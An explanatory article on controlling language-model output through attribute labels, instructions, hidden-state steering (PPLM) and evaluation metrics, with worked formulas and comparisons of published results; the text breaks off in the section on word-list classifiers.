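# Controlling text generation with readable attributes, hidden-state steering and soft prompts

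## What does it mean to control a language model's text?

Controlled text generation is the task of making a language model produce text with a chosen property, or attribute, such as a positive tone, a sixth-grade reading level or sentences of about twelve words. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Without further direction, it writes the kind of text that its training made likely, which is often not what a user needs. A clinic may want to remove the jargon from a leaflet without changing the facts, and a teacher may want the same story at three levels of difficulty. Since 2019 researchers have worked on this by giving models readable labels and instructions, by altering the numbers that models compute internally, and by adding trained vectors to their input.

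In their survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) require that the text meet the stated condition and also remain fluent, helpful and varied. Their example of a failure is a reply about growing tomatoes that stays on topic but reads badly: "Tomatoes need sun water good grow."

### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first turns each token into an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives the example of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers.

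The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector that a model holds for a token at a given layer is the token's hidden state. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, and each part adds something to the hidden state. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update for layer ℓ as a sum:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

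Because the hidden state is a sum, someone who wants to steer the text can add a vector of their own to it, and the later layers will process the result like any other hidden state.

Attention moves information between tokens. For the current token, the layer computes a vector called a query and compares it with another vector, called a key, for each token up to and including it. The better the match, the more that token's value, a third vector, contributes to the update. The output at each position depends only on that position and the ones before it (*Think before you speak*, 2023). A word or bare vector at the start of the input can therefore influence everything that follows.

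After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into one score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive probabilities that sum to one. The program then samples a token from these probabilities (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024), appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

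### From p(text) to p(text | attribute)

An ordinary language model assigns any text x a probability p(x), which is a product of next-token probabilities. Control means sampling instead from p(x | a), the probability of the text given that it has attribute a. One way to do this is to generate many texts and discard those without the attribute. If one text in a thousand has it, each success takes a thousand attempts on average.

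Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, use a cheaper route that works token by token. Write $x_t$ for the next token, $x_{\text{before}}$ for all the text before it, and $x_{\text{up to }t}$ for the two together. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x_t \mid x_{\text{before}}, a) \propto p(a \mid x_{\text{up to }t}) \; p(x_t \mid x_{\text{before}})$$

The language model already computes the last factor. The factor before it is the probability that the text will have the attribute if it continues with this token, which a separate classifier can estimate. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The full formula also divides by $p(a \mid x_{\text{before}})$, but that number is the same for every candidate token, so we can multiply the two factors and rescale the products to sum to one.

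Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The patient has ..." and the desired attribute is plain language. To keep the sum short, we treat each candidate phrase as one token and ignore all other tokens.

| Candidate | Model's probability | Classifier: plain language? | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hypertension | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| high blood pressure | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.79 |

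The products sum to 0.34, and dividing by that total gives the last column. The preference has reversed, yet "hypertension" still turns up about one time in five, because the model thought it much the likelier phrase. (The classifier's two numbers happen to sum to one here. They need not, since each answers a separate question.)

The classifier must predict from an unfinished text whether the finished one will have the attribute. Yang and Klein train it for this by cutting each labelled example off at every possible point and giving each fragment the label of the whole text. The benefit shows in a sample on the topic of space, where the program wrote of a "mysterious ship" because the phrase led easily to a mention of Earth. "Earth" was on the list of words that defined the topic, but "ship" was not.

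A user can also strengthen the control. Squaring the classifier's scores in the example moves the probabilities to about 0.03 and 0.97. Yang and Klein point out that this departs from Bayes' rule, and they avoid it. Other methods rely on such a strength setting, and it is usually what damages the text.

The same formula helps describe the alternatives. A developer can train a model to compute the left-hand side directly by supplying the attribute as part of the input. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) keeps the two factors on the right separate, as Yang and Klein do, but uses the classifier to adjust the model's internal numbers. Fixed steering vectors and soft prompts estimate neither factor during generation. A developer can find out whether they approximate p(x | a) only by examining the resulting text.

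### Where control can enter

Methods can control a language model's text at five points, from training to the sampling of each token. An, Park and colleagues (2026) group methods similarly in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* and note what each requires of the user.

| Point of entry | What changes | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Labels or instructions accompany the text, and training adjusts the model's weights | Labelled text and computing time |
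| Input words | The prompt names the attribute | Only the ability to send a prompt |
| Input vectors | Trained vectors join the token embeddings | Training examples and access to the model's internals |
| Hidden states | A classifier's feedback or a fixed vector shifts them | Access to the internals and a choice of layer |
| Output probabilities | Some candidate tokens become likelier, others less so | Access to the logits, and usually a classifier or word statistics |

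Attribute conditioning uses training data to teach a model to generate text that matches a readable value in its input, such as a reading grade, an instruction or a control code (a label placed before the text). Hidden-state steering shifts the model's hidden states during generation without changing the prompt or the weights, using either feedback from a classifier or a fixed direction called a steering vector. Soft prompts are trained vectors in the input or attention layers of a frozen model (one whose weights stay unchanged), and they need not correspond to any words.

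Methods that act on output probabilities, such as FUDGE, fall outside these families but are useful comparisons. In a very simple version, An and colleagues count which tokens are unusually common in, say, elementary-level texts. During generation, they consider the tokens that are already plausible under the model and add a constant to the logits of those most typical of the target level. They tested this on three reading levels with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without instruction training. Prompting produced the requested level 37% of the time, barely better than guessing, and adding the constant raised this to 85%. A model trained to follow instructions would probably have responded better to the prompt, so the size of the gap is specific to this setting.

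Published classifications sometimes disagree. An and colleagues classify prefix-tuning, an early soft-prompt method, as a training method because its vectors have to be trained, while Liang and colleagues classify it under inference, when the model is in use, because the model's own weights don't change. An and colleagues count PPLM, the method of Dathathri and colleagues, as hidden-state steering, but *How to Control Sentiment in Text Generation* (Lorandi and Belz, 2023) lists it as a change to output probabilities. Most such cases can be settled by looking at what the method directly alters. PPLM alters keys and values inside the layers, which then changes the output probabilities, so it counts as hidden-state steering.

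Some systems have features of more than one category. *LingGen* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2024) lets a user specify up to 40 numerical attributes, such as word count. A small network converts them into a vector, which is combined with the embedding of the first token. The model receives the control as a vector, but the user sets readable numbers, so the system belongs with attribute conditioning.

### Measuring the result

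When an attribute has categories, such as positive and negative sentiment, the usual measure is control accuracy, the share of generated texts that a classifier assigns to the requested category. The result depends heavily on the classifier. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) scored the sentiment of texts from one system, GeDi, with three classifiers and obtained 95%, 97.6% and 81%, so they report the average of the three.

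People and classifiers can disagree by more than that. Human annotators found the target sentiment in 19.3% of the samples that Dathathri and colleagues generated from an unmodified GPT-2, while a classifier found it in 52.2%. A classifier with only two labels must assign one of them even to neutral text, which probably explains much of the difference. An accuracy near 50% on such a test therefore isn't evidence of control.

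Control over numerical attributes can be measured by squared error, the square of the difference between the requested value and the value in the text. A sentence of 15 words has an error of 25 if the target was 10. Elgaar and Amiri rescale each attribute by its standard deviation, the typical spread of its values in the training data, so that they can average over attributes with different units. On that scale, the squared error between two unrelated texts from the same source should average 2. A model with no control scored 2.00 in their tests, so a score above 2 is worse than ignoring the request.

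The standard automatic measure of fluency is perplexity. A second language model reads the generated text and assigns a probability to each of its n tokens, and the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_{\text{before}})\right)$$

If the second model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Low perplexity means that the text is predictable, but not necessarily well written. Yang and Klein had their programs complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets, and measured a perplexity of 44.3 for plain GPT-2's text and 333.8 for Shakespeare's, whose English is unlike the scoring model's training text. In the 2026 comparison, Lorandi and Belz therefore prefer SLOR, a variant that corrects for how rare the individual words are. On sentiment control, Falcon 40B's text had a perplexity of 1,911 with a simple prompt and PPLM's had 30,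 but their SLOR scores were nearly equal, at 12.7 and 12.9. Many studies also ask people to rate fluency, commonly from 1 to 5.

Repetitive text can get a good perplexity score because it is easy to predict. Diversity measures detect this repetition. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in the output divided by the total number of n-word sequences, so "very good, very good, very good" has a Distinct-1 of one third. In Lorandi and Belz's topic tests, the model CTRL had the best perplexity of all the systems, 17.9, but only 8.5% of its three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 59% to 89% for the other systems.

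### Why accuracy alone rewards broken text

In the Bayes formula, the classifier's factor measures only how likely the text is to have the attribute, while the language model's factor keeps the text readable. A method that maximises only attribute accuracy drops the second factor, so the highest-scoring text for "positive review" may be a string of happy adjectives. Dathathri and colleagues warn that, without a safeguard, their own procedure soon produces unrealistic text that the classifier still scores highly. They counter this by penalising changes that move the model's predictions too far from the original ones.

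Elgaar and Amiri's results show that a method can control text well but make it less fluent, or the reverse. Mix&Match, which repeatedly proposes word replacements and tends to keep those that improve a combined score, had one of the lowest control errors at 1.58, but its perplexity was 165. PPLM's text was fluent, with a perplexity of 10.7, but its control error of 5.99 was higher than that of uncontrolled text. Ranking the two methods on either measure alone would therefore be misleading. Steering vectors can also make text less coherent. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), coherence fell to 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 for prompting, and the steered text was more often repetitive or disconnected.

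Newer benchmarks capture the trade-off in a single score. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, have a language model grade each output from 0 to 2 on three points: whether the requested concept is present, whether the text answers the instruction, and whether it is fluent. They combine the grades with a harmonic mean, which is closer to the lowest grade than an ordinary average is. For example, grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5 instead of 1.67. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) explicitly sets the total to zero if any grade is zero. A combined score hides which part failed, so the separate grades are still worth reporting.

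### Grounds for comparing methods

Such scores measure only control, one of three ways in which the families differ. Control here means how closely the text matches the requested attribute and how much fluency is lost in the process. Transparency is whether a person can read the control signal and tell what the model is being asked to do. Flexibility is how much work it takes to add an attribute, combine several, adjust their strength or move the control signal to another model.

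A method can do well on one criterion and badly on another. A plain instruction is about as transparent and flexible as a control can be, because anyone can read it and change it by typing a different sentence. But when Elgaar and Amiri gave numerical targets to an instruction-trained Llama model with 70 billion parameters, its average error was 3.11, well above the 2.00 of a model given no targets. LingGen, which was trained specifically for those attributes, had an average error of 1.08, but it cannot accept an attribute outside its fixed list of 40 until someone writes and validates a program to measure it.

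## How is a model trained to follow readable attributes?

LingGen's list of attributes is fixed because developers have to choose them before training begins. During training, the model sees many texts with their attribute values attached, and it learns how text with one value differs from text with another. The recipe has four steps:

1. Measure or label the attribute in every training text. A program can count words, a classifier can estimate toxicity, and a web address already shows where a text came from.
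2. Put the value beside the text, usually in front of it.
3. Train the model to predict each token from the value and the earlier tokens.
4. At generation, supply the value that the new text should have.

For a text x with attribute value a, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{\text{before}}, a)$$

This is the usual loss for next-token prediction, with a added to the model's input. It contains no penalty for ignoring a, so a model learns to use the value only as far as the value helps it predict the text. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, express that help as a quantity from information theory. If C is the earlier text, Y the continuation and F the label, the quantity is

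$$I(Y; F \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F)$$

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the lowest average loss a model can reach from the earlier text alone, and the second is the lowest it can reach when it also has the label. If a review opens with "I hated every minute", the label "negative" adds almost no information, so the model learns little about the label from that review.

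### CTRL and its list of codes

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) used this method to train a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text. Nobody had to label the texts by hand, because the codes came from structure already in the data. Wikipedia articles got the code "Wikipedia", posts from each of 45 Reddit forums got a code for their forum, and Amazon reviews got "Reviews" followed by a star rating. The code was the first token of every training sequence, so it could influence every later token.

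In the published samples, changing the code changed how the model continued the same opening words. After "A knife", the code "Horror" led to a story with screams and a spider, while "Reviews" led to praise for a kitchen tool. Web addresses gave finer control, because in part of the training data each page's text came after its address. Keskar and colleagues invented a CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the year. The model wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. These are chosen examples, so they don't show how often the codes work.

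A code represents the patterns in text from its source, which may differ from what the code's name suggests. Keskar and colleagues saw this when they used the model with Bayes' rule to rank the sources most likely to have produced a given sentence. The top source for "Global warming is a lie" was a forum for simple explanations, but adding a full stop changed it to a forum for unpopular opinions.

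The list of codes was also short, at about 50 by Dathathri and colleagues' count. They wanted to compare CTRL with their own method on seven topics but found suitable codes for only five, with none for military or space. A user can't add a missing topic by inventing a code, because the model wasn't trained on text with that code. Someone has to collect examples and train the model further, and the original training took about two weeks on 256 processor cores.

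### Labels for quality and preference

A text's source is only a rough guide to whether anyone would want more like it, so Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labelled text by quality in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. For toxicity, they ran a classifier over every sentence in the training data and put a "good" or "bad" token before it. They used this labelled text to train a small model with 124 million parameters during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. At generation, they supplied the "good" token.

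The average toxicity score of the model's text fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Deleting the toxic documents also reduces toxicity, but labelling them lets the model learn from them without producing toxic text by default. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling each sentence worked much better than labelling whole documents, and that adding labels only after ordinary pretraining reduced toxicity far less than using them from the start. The same classifier labelled the training data and scored the results, so some of the improvement may be specific to that classifier.

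Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, replaced the two tokens with grades from 0 to 9 for seven attributes, including quality, humour and toxicity. They intended it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually trains a model towards a single score and leaves the user nothing to adjust. The method works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict the grades that people gave to chatbot replies.
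2. Use it to grade a much larger set of conversations.
3. Fine-tune a language model (train it further on a smaller dataset) to write each reply from the prompt and the reply's grades.
4. Generate new replies with quality set to 9, grade them with the first model, and fine-tune again on the results.

Most of the benefit came from adding human grades to the training data. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4 score replies to 80 prompts and compared the totals with those of ChatGPT-3.5. Their model reached 79.7% of ChatGPT's score without grades, 96.2% when human grades were added to the same data, and 104.2% with the full SteerLM method. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, which SteerLM gave, but human judges also preferred SteerLM, by a slightly smaller margin.

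The individual settings were less precise than a ten-point scale suggests. On 100 provocative prompts, toxicity settings of 0, 3, 6 and 9 produced average toxicity scores of 0.063, 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104, which are in the right order but cover a narrow range. In one example, raising the humour setting changed the response abruptly rather than gradually. When asked for a joke, the model replied that it didn't know any at settings up to 6, and told one at 9.

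### Labels in pretraining since 2025

Much of the recent work puts labels back into pretraining, and some of it aims to make training more efficient as well as to control the output. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduced MeCo, a method that places the domain name of each document's source before its text for the first 90% of training and uses plain documents for the rest. A model trained without the plain phase depended too much on its labels. With no domain name in the prompt, it scored 28.8% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 42.7% for an ordinary model.

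A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched an ordinary model's average test score while using a third less training data. Users could also steer it by putting a web address, even an invented one, before the prompt. It answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly when given the address of a trivia site, compared with 53.6% when given the address of the message board 4chan.

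Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) found the benefits less dependable in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. They trained models of similar size with web addresses, quality scores, or labels for topic and format. Only the addresses made training faster, and the researchers could not reproduce MeCo's gains on test questions. Adding a quality score to the address cancelled the benefit. The average test score was 47.8 with the address alone, 46.1 with both, and 46.7 with no labels. The topic and format labels were effective for steering, even though they did not make training faster.

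Fan and colleagues also had a way to turn up a label's influence after training. They computed the logits for the next token twice, with the label and without it, and extended the difference:

$$\text{logits} = \text{logits}_{\text{without}} + \gamma\,(\text{logits}_{\text{with}} - \text{logits}_{\text{without}})$$

The label has no effect when γ is 0 and its ordinary effect when γ is 1. In the experiments, γ was mostly set to 1.5. This doubles the computation per token, and the resulting probabilities no longer match those the model learned.

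Dependence on labels can also make a model worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short context. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) attributes weaker results on some tasks to this effect. If the label always supplied those properties in training, the model had less need to learn to infer them.

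Castillo and colleagues went furthest in making a model depend on its labels. They cut the training text into segments of roughly 256 tokens and labelled each one with the features present or absent in it, from a list of 844. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another model's hidden states as a few active features, and each has a description in ordinary language. They also spliced documents together so that the earlier text would predict the next text less well, which makes the label more informative in terms of the formula above. The resulting model, Mancelle-3B, predicts labels for its own next segment, but a user can override them with a one-sentence description.

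The labels enter through a separate network that the text cannot alter. To see why this matters, suppose that f is a property such as "written in the style of Reddit". A model that receives only text has to infer it:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{\text{before}}) = \sum_f p(x_t \mid x_{\text{before}}, f)\; p(f \mid x_{\text{before}})$$

A few Reddit-like sentences in the prompt raise the last factor, so the output also takes on a Reddit-like style. If the user supplies f directly, that factor disappears.

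Castillo and colleagues tested the idea by having another language model write additions to the prompt that were meant to remove the requested concept from the reply. Mancelle kept 92% of its concept score, while Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-trained model of similar size that was given the request in its prompt, kept 26%. Mancelle's general ability was lower, with 35% on a standard knowledge test against Qwen's 57%, but Qwen had trained on more than 20 times as much text. Labelling also takes a lot of computing. It took 5% to 10% of the total here because the researchers reused the same labelled text nearly ten times. Labelling enough text to train without repeats would have taken about half as much computing as the training itself.

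### Instructions as labels

Most users set attributes by typing a request. This works because developers fine-tune models on pairs of instructions and suitable responses, a process called instruction tuning. The instruction takes the place of a control code, and the model learns p(response | instruction). Keskar and colleagues had already come close to this in 2019 with their codes for translation and question answering, which were templates that mixed fixed labels with ordinary sentences.

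Replacing control codes with sentences meant that attributes no longer had to come from a fixed list. The words of an instruction already appear throughout the model's pretraining data, so a request for "a polite refusal in under fifty words" can work even if no training example contained it. A control code has no meaning from pretraining unless its name happens to be an informative word. Dong and colleagues also note earlier findings that fine-tuning on many tasks lets models perform tasks outside the training set.

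Written feedback can also replace numerical grades. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) conditions replies on written feedback from GPT-3.5 and compares this approach with SteerLM, which uses numerical grades. With written feedback, the model's perplexity stayed close to that of an established alignment method, while SteerLM's became very large. However, the test used a reimplementation of SteerLM with a different training procedure, so the result is weak evidence about the original.

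Castillo and colleagues made a more direct comparison by fine-tuning two copies of a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the same conversations, one with the desired concept stated as an instruction and the other with a SteerLM-style list of features and levels. The instruction produced stronger steering than the list, and even than Mancelle, although Castillo and colleagues say that the set-up favoured the instruction. Under one kind of written attack, the instruction copy kept 85% of its concept score and the list copy kept 73%, but under a second kind they kept 69% and 82%. Against optimised soft prompts, neither copy kept more than 42%, while Mancelle kept at least 81%.

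Instruction tuning usually lacks measured labels. When a developer trains with word counts as labels, a program checks that the count is correct for every text. In instruction data, "keep it short" is paired with a response that somebody considered short, and exact numbers are rarer. Plain requests therefore work least well when the target is a number. Alhafni, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Text Generation with Fine-Grained Linguistic Control*, asked GPT-3.5 to match the style of particular writers on dozens of numerical measures, and its text fell in the right range only 22% of the time.

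### Training on numerical attributes

Alhafni and colleagues trained their system, which later comparisons call PTG, on 84,824 blog posts and reviews by 251 authors. They used programs to measure each text's length, readability, parts of speech, grammatical relations and rhetorical structure. They then averaged the measurements for each author and divided every attribute's range into ten bins with about equal numbers of examples. Each bin became a new token, and they placed these tokens before the text. This turns a numerical target into something like a set of control codes. The model can't distinguish between values in the same bin, and it has to learn the order of the bins from examples.

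MCTune (Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a model to follow instructions that define each attribute in words and give its target value as a number. The definitions make the prompts long, which increases the compute needed for training.

Elgaar and Amiri keep the numbers as numbers. Their 40 attributes include counts of words, sentences and dependent clauses, the share of words that are unique, and the total age at which people typically learn the words. LingGen first standardises each value, so that 0 means average for the training data and 1 means one standard deviation above average. For attribute i with standardised value $L_i$, it then computes the vector

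$$e_i = W L_i + b + T_i$$

W and b are the same for all attributes, so the system needs $T_i$, a learned vector for each attribute, to distinguish a long sentence from a large number of nouns. A small two-layer transformer processes the vectors together and can learn how the attributes depend on one another. LingGen then takes the largest value in each position across all the vectors, which produces a single vector regardless of how many attributes the user has set. A final projection makes this vector the same length as the language model's embeddings.

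LingGen adds this vector to the embedding of the first token, which marks the beginning of the text. When Elgaar and Amiri added the vector to every token instead, the error rose from 0.90 to 3.52 and the perplexity from 16 to 734. They attribute this to the inputs no longer resembling those the language model had been trained on.

A user may want to set two attributes and leave the other 38 free. To prepare the model for this, Elgaar and Amiri hide some attributes in each training example. LingGen leaves the hidden ones out of the calculation altogether, because a value of 0 would be a request for an average text. The share x that it hides comes from a truncated Pareto distribution, which makes small values common and large ones rare:

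$$p(x) = \frac{b}{1 - 2^{-b}} \cdot \frac{1}{(x+1)^{b+1}}, \qquad 0 \le x \le 1$$

This b is a separate setting that controls how quickly the probability falls. Elgaar and Amiri set it to 5, so about three quarters of the examples hide less than 30% of the attributes and about one in ten hides more than half. On average, 32 of the 40 attributes remain visible. A fixed rate of 30% would always show the model 28 attributes, never just one or all 40.

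In the published test, this masking had an error of 0.90, compared with 1.13 for masking at a fixed rate and 1.01 for no masking. LingGen also scored 0.90 with all 40 attributes set, so the test probably used the full set. If so, the test shows that this masking unexpectedly helps when many attributes are set, but not whether it improves control when the user sets only a few, which was its purpose.

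### The comparison and its limits

Elgaar and Amiri compared LingGen with other methods with 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 attributes set at once. The table gives the mean squared error in standardised units, where lower is better.

| Method | Average | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | Time per token (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingGen | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.10 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 25 |
| PTG | 1.71 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 2.29 | 1.61 | 0.60 | 76 |
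| No control | 2.00 | 1.96 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.03 | 25 |
| MCTune, Llama 2-7B | 2.44 | 3.15 | 2.39 | 2.06 | 2.07 | 2.51 | 68 |
| Prompted Llama 3.1-70B | 3.11 | 4.22 | 3.22 | 2.63 | 2.36 | 3.11 | 162 |
| PPLM | 5.99 | – | – | – | – | 5.99 | 1,515 |

LingGen has the best average and adds no measurable time to generation. PPLM, which adjusts hidden states at every token, took 61 times as long as the uncontrolled model. Elgaar and Amiri therefore ran it only with 40 attributes, so its "average" is a single result.

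PTG was clearly better than LingGen when all 40 attributes were set. Its advantage disappeared when fewer were set, and with ten or fewer it was about as accurate as using no control, probably because Alhafni and colleagues always gave the model a complete set of values. PTG would be the better choice for someone who can specify all 40 attributes, perhaps by measuring an existing text, and LingGen for someone who only wants short sentences.

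An average error of 1.08 is also less impressive than its distance from 2.00 suggests. A program that ignored every request and always wrote text with exactly average values would have an error of 1.00 on standardised targets. No real program writes such text, but a model can still lower its error partly by avoiding extremes. The results for single attributes are better evidence that LingGen follows its targets. It missed the requested number of words by 1.8 on average, compared with 8.4 for PTG, 10.4 for prompted Llama and 14.1 for the uncontrolled model. The overall error must then come largely from other attributes. In one published sample, the target was two sentences with three dependent clauses, and LingGen wrote two sentences with none.

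Several features of the test favoured LingGen. Apart from prompted Llama and one version of MCTune, every method ran on OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter language model from 2022. Using the same model makes the comparison equal in one sense, but a small model may disadvantage methods designed for large ones. MCTune's average error was 11.46 on OPT-350M and 2.44 on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. LingGen's performance also depends on its base model. Its error was 2.04 on Pythia-410M and 2.47 on GPT-2, which is no better than expected from unrelated text.

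PPLM and the other methods that steer during generation were also at a disadvantage because they need an attribute measure with a gradient, which a program that counts clauses doesn't have. Elgaar and Amiri therefore trained a network to estimate all 40 values. Its squared error was only 0.16 on ordinary test texts, but the correlation between the control errors it estimated and the true ones was 0.8. A method that repeatedly adjusts text to improve its estimated values can exploit the network's mistakes, whereas the exact programs determined the final score. LingGen was trained on the exact values throughout. PPLM's score of 5.99 therefore reflects the estimator's errors as well as PPLM's own performance.

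The test of prompting used one fixed prompt and a model from 2024, so its result of 3.11 is a poor guide to what current models can do with a better prompt or a chance to count and revise.

The evidence on fluency is weaker. Two members of the authors' institution rated texts for 40 sets of targets, giving LingGen 4.60 out of 5 and PTG 4.20. Their agreement was only fair, and they did not rate text from Llama or PPLM.

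### Correlated and contradictory targets

For each target in the LingGen test, the researchers measured a real text that the model had not seen, selected some of its values, and asked for a new text with the same values. At least one text with each combination therefore already existed. A teacher who fills in the values by hand can easily ask for an impossible combination, such as two sentences, 30 words in total and 25 words per sentence.

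Attributes can also conflict without being impossible to combine. Elgaar and Amiri set 20 randomly chosen attributes at a time and compared the error on attribute i when attribute j was and was not among them:

$$\Delta_{i \leftarrow j} = \mathbb{E}[\text{error}_i \mid j \text{ set}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{error}_i \mid j \text{ not set}]$$

A negative value means that setting j helps. Setting the number of sentences made the number of words per sentence more accurate, as expected from arithmetic, but made the number of dependent clauses less accurate. Requests for a high share of unique words interfered with total length and reading level, because longer texts repeat words and simple texts use a small vocabulary.

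Correlations in the training data cause a different problem, even with a single attribute. In *FAST*, Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write news headlines, using a code to specify "short" or "long". Some kinds of article usually have long headlines, and a classifier could predict the headline's length from the article alone with 73% accuracy. The code was partly redundant, so the model learned to rely on the article as well. It produced the requested length 89.6% of the time when that matched the original headline's length, and 64.1% of the time when it didn't.

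To fix this, they supplied the missing combinations. They had the model write a headline of the other length for each article, kept those that came out correctly, and trained again on the enlarged dataset. On a test with equal numbers of long and short headlines, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 82.5%. On sentences for reviews of scientific papers, where the attribute was one of nine purposes, it rose from 76.5% to 87.1%.

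The same difficulty probably affects the grades used for chatbots. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected ratings for a successor to SteerLM and found a correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness. Such data contain very few replies that are correct but unhelpful, so a model trained on them has few examples of how the two attributes differ.

Alhafni and colleagues came closest to testing unusual combinations of numerical targets. They took an author's values, moved one attribute to a different bin, and left the rest alone. They counted any change in the right direction as a success. For many attributes, the success rate peaked at certain distances from the original value and fell towards the extremes. They don't explain why, but making a large change to one value while holding dozens of related ones fixed creates a combination that the model is unlikely to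 have seen.

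## How does a classifier steer hidden states during generation?

PPLM (Plug and Play Language Model) steers an already trained model toward an attribute, so developers don't have to choose the attribute before training. In 2019 Dathathri and colleagues built it from an unmodified GPT-2 with 345 million parameters and a far smaller classifier, which estimates the probability that a text has the attribute. Before sampling each token, PPLM adjusts the hidden states GPT-2 has stored for the earlier text to raise the classifier's estimate.

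### PPLM step by step

The stored numbers are the keys and values of every earlier token at every layer. Programs normally keep them in memory to avoid computing them again. Dathathri and colleagues call this store the history, $H_t$, and they change nothing else, because earlier text affects later predictions only through it. For each new token, PPLM goes through six steps:

1. Run the language model on the latest token and the history (a forward pass). The classifier computes p(a | x) from the result.
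2. Work back through the layers to find the gradient of log p(a | x) (a backward pass). The gradient has one number for each entry in the history, which shows how fast log p(a | x) would rise if that entry increased.
3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to ΔH, the running total of changes, which starts at zero.
4. Repeat the first three steps from the changed history, for three to ten updates in all.
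5. Run the model once more with the changed history to get new next-token probabilities.
6. Blend these with the original probabilities, sample from the ten likeliest tokens, and append the result to the text.

If G is the gradient from the second step, the update in the third step is

$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\,\frac{G}{\lVert G \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

The step size α sets the strength of the control. It was 0.01 in most of the experiments and two or three times that for unlikely pairings, such as a text about religion that opens with "The potato". Dividing each layer's gradient by its length raised to the power γ makes the step sizes more even. At γ = 1, every step has length α.

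PPLM protects fluency in two ways. The first is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones. PPLM includes this penalty in the gradient with a weight of 0.01. The penalty has no effect on the first update, because the two sets of probabilities are still identical, but its effect grows as they move apart.

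The second safeguard is the blend in the last step. If p is the original probability of a token and p̃ the new one, PPLM samples from

$$p_{\text{final}} \propto \tilde{p}^{\,g}\, p^{\,1-g}$$

with g between 0.8 and 0.95. Suppose that steering has raised a token from one in a million to 0.5. With g = 0.8 the formula cuts this to about 0.04 before rescaling, and with g = 0.95 to about 0.26. A token that the original model considered nearly impossible therefore has a harder time getting through, but it still can.

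### One update in numbers

The calculation is easier to follow with a hidden state of only two numbers. To keep it short, we change this state directly instead of the history, and leave out the normalisation and the KL penalty. Let the hidden state be h = (1, 0) and the classifier's weights w = (−1, 2). The classifier's score is w·h = −1, and the logistic function turns this into a probability of 1/(1 + e) = 0.27. The gradient is

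$$\nabla_h \log p = (1-p)\,w = 0.73 \times (-1, 2) = (-0.73,\ 1.46)$$

A step of size 0.5 moves the hidden state to about (0.63, 0.73), where the score is 0.83 and the probability 0.70.

The classifier never touches the output words, but they change too, because the model computes their logits from the same hidden state. Suppose the vocabulary has two words with output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their logits were 1 and 0 and are now 0.63 and 0.73, so the second word's probability rises from 0.27 to 0.52. (Both probabilities start at 0.27 only because of the numbers chosen.)

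| Updates | Hidden state | Attribute probability | Second word's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1 | (0.63, 0.73) | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 2 | (0.48, 1.04) | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 3 | (0.40, 1.20) | 0.88 | 0.69 |

The updates get smaller because the factor 1 − p shrinks as the classifier becomes more certain. PPLM's normalisation weakens this effect, which is one reason it needs the other safeguards. Blending with g = 0.9 after the first update would bring the second word back from 0.52 to 0.50.

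### Word lists and trained classifiers

The simplest attribute model in PPLM is a bag of words, which is a list of words that define a topic. It has no trained parameters. The attribute's log-probability is the log of the total probability that the next token is on the list:

$$\log p(a \mid x) = \log \sum_i p_{t+1}(w_i)$$

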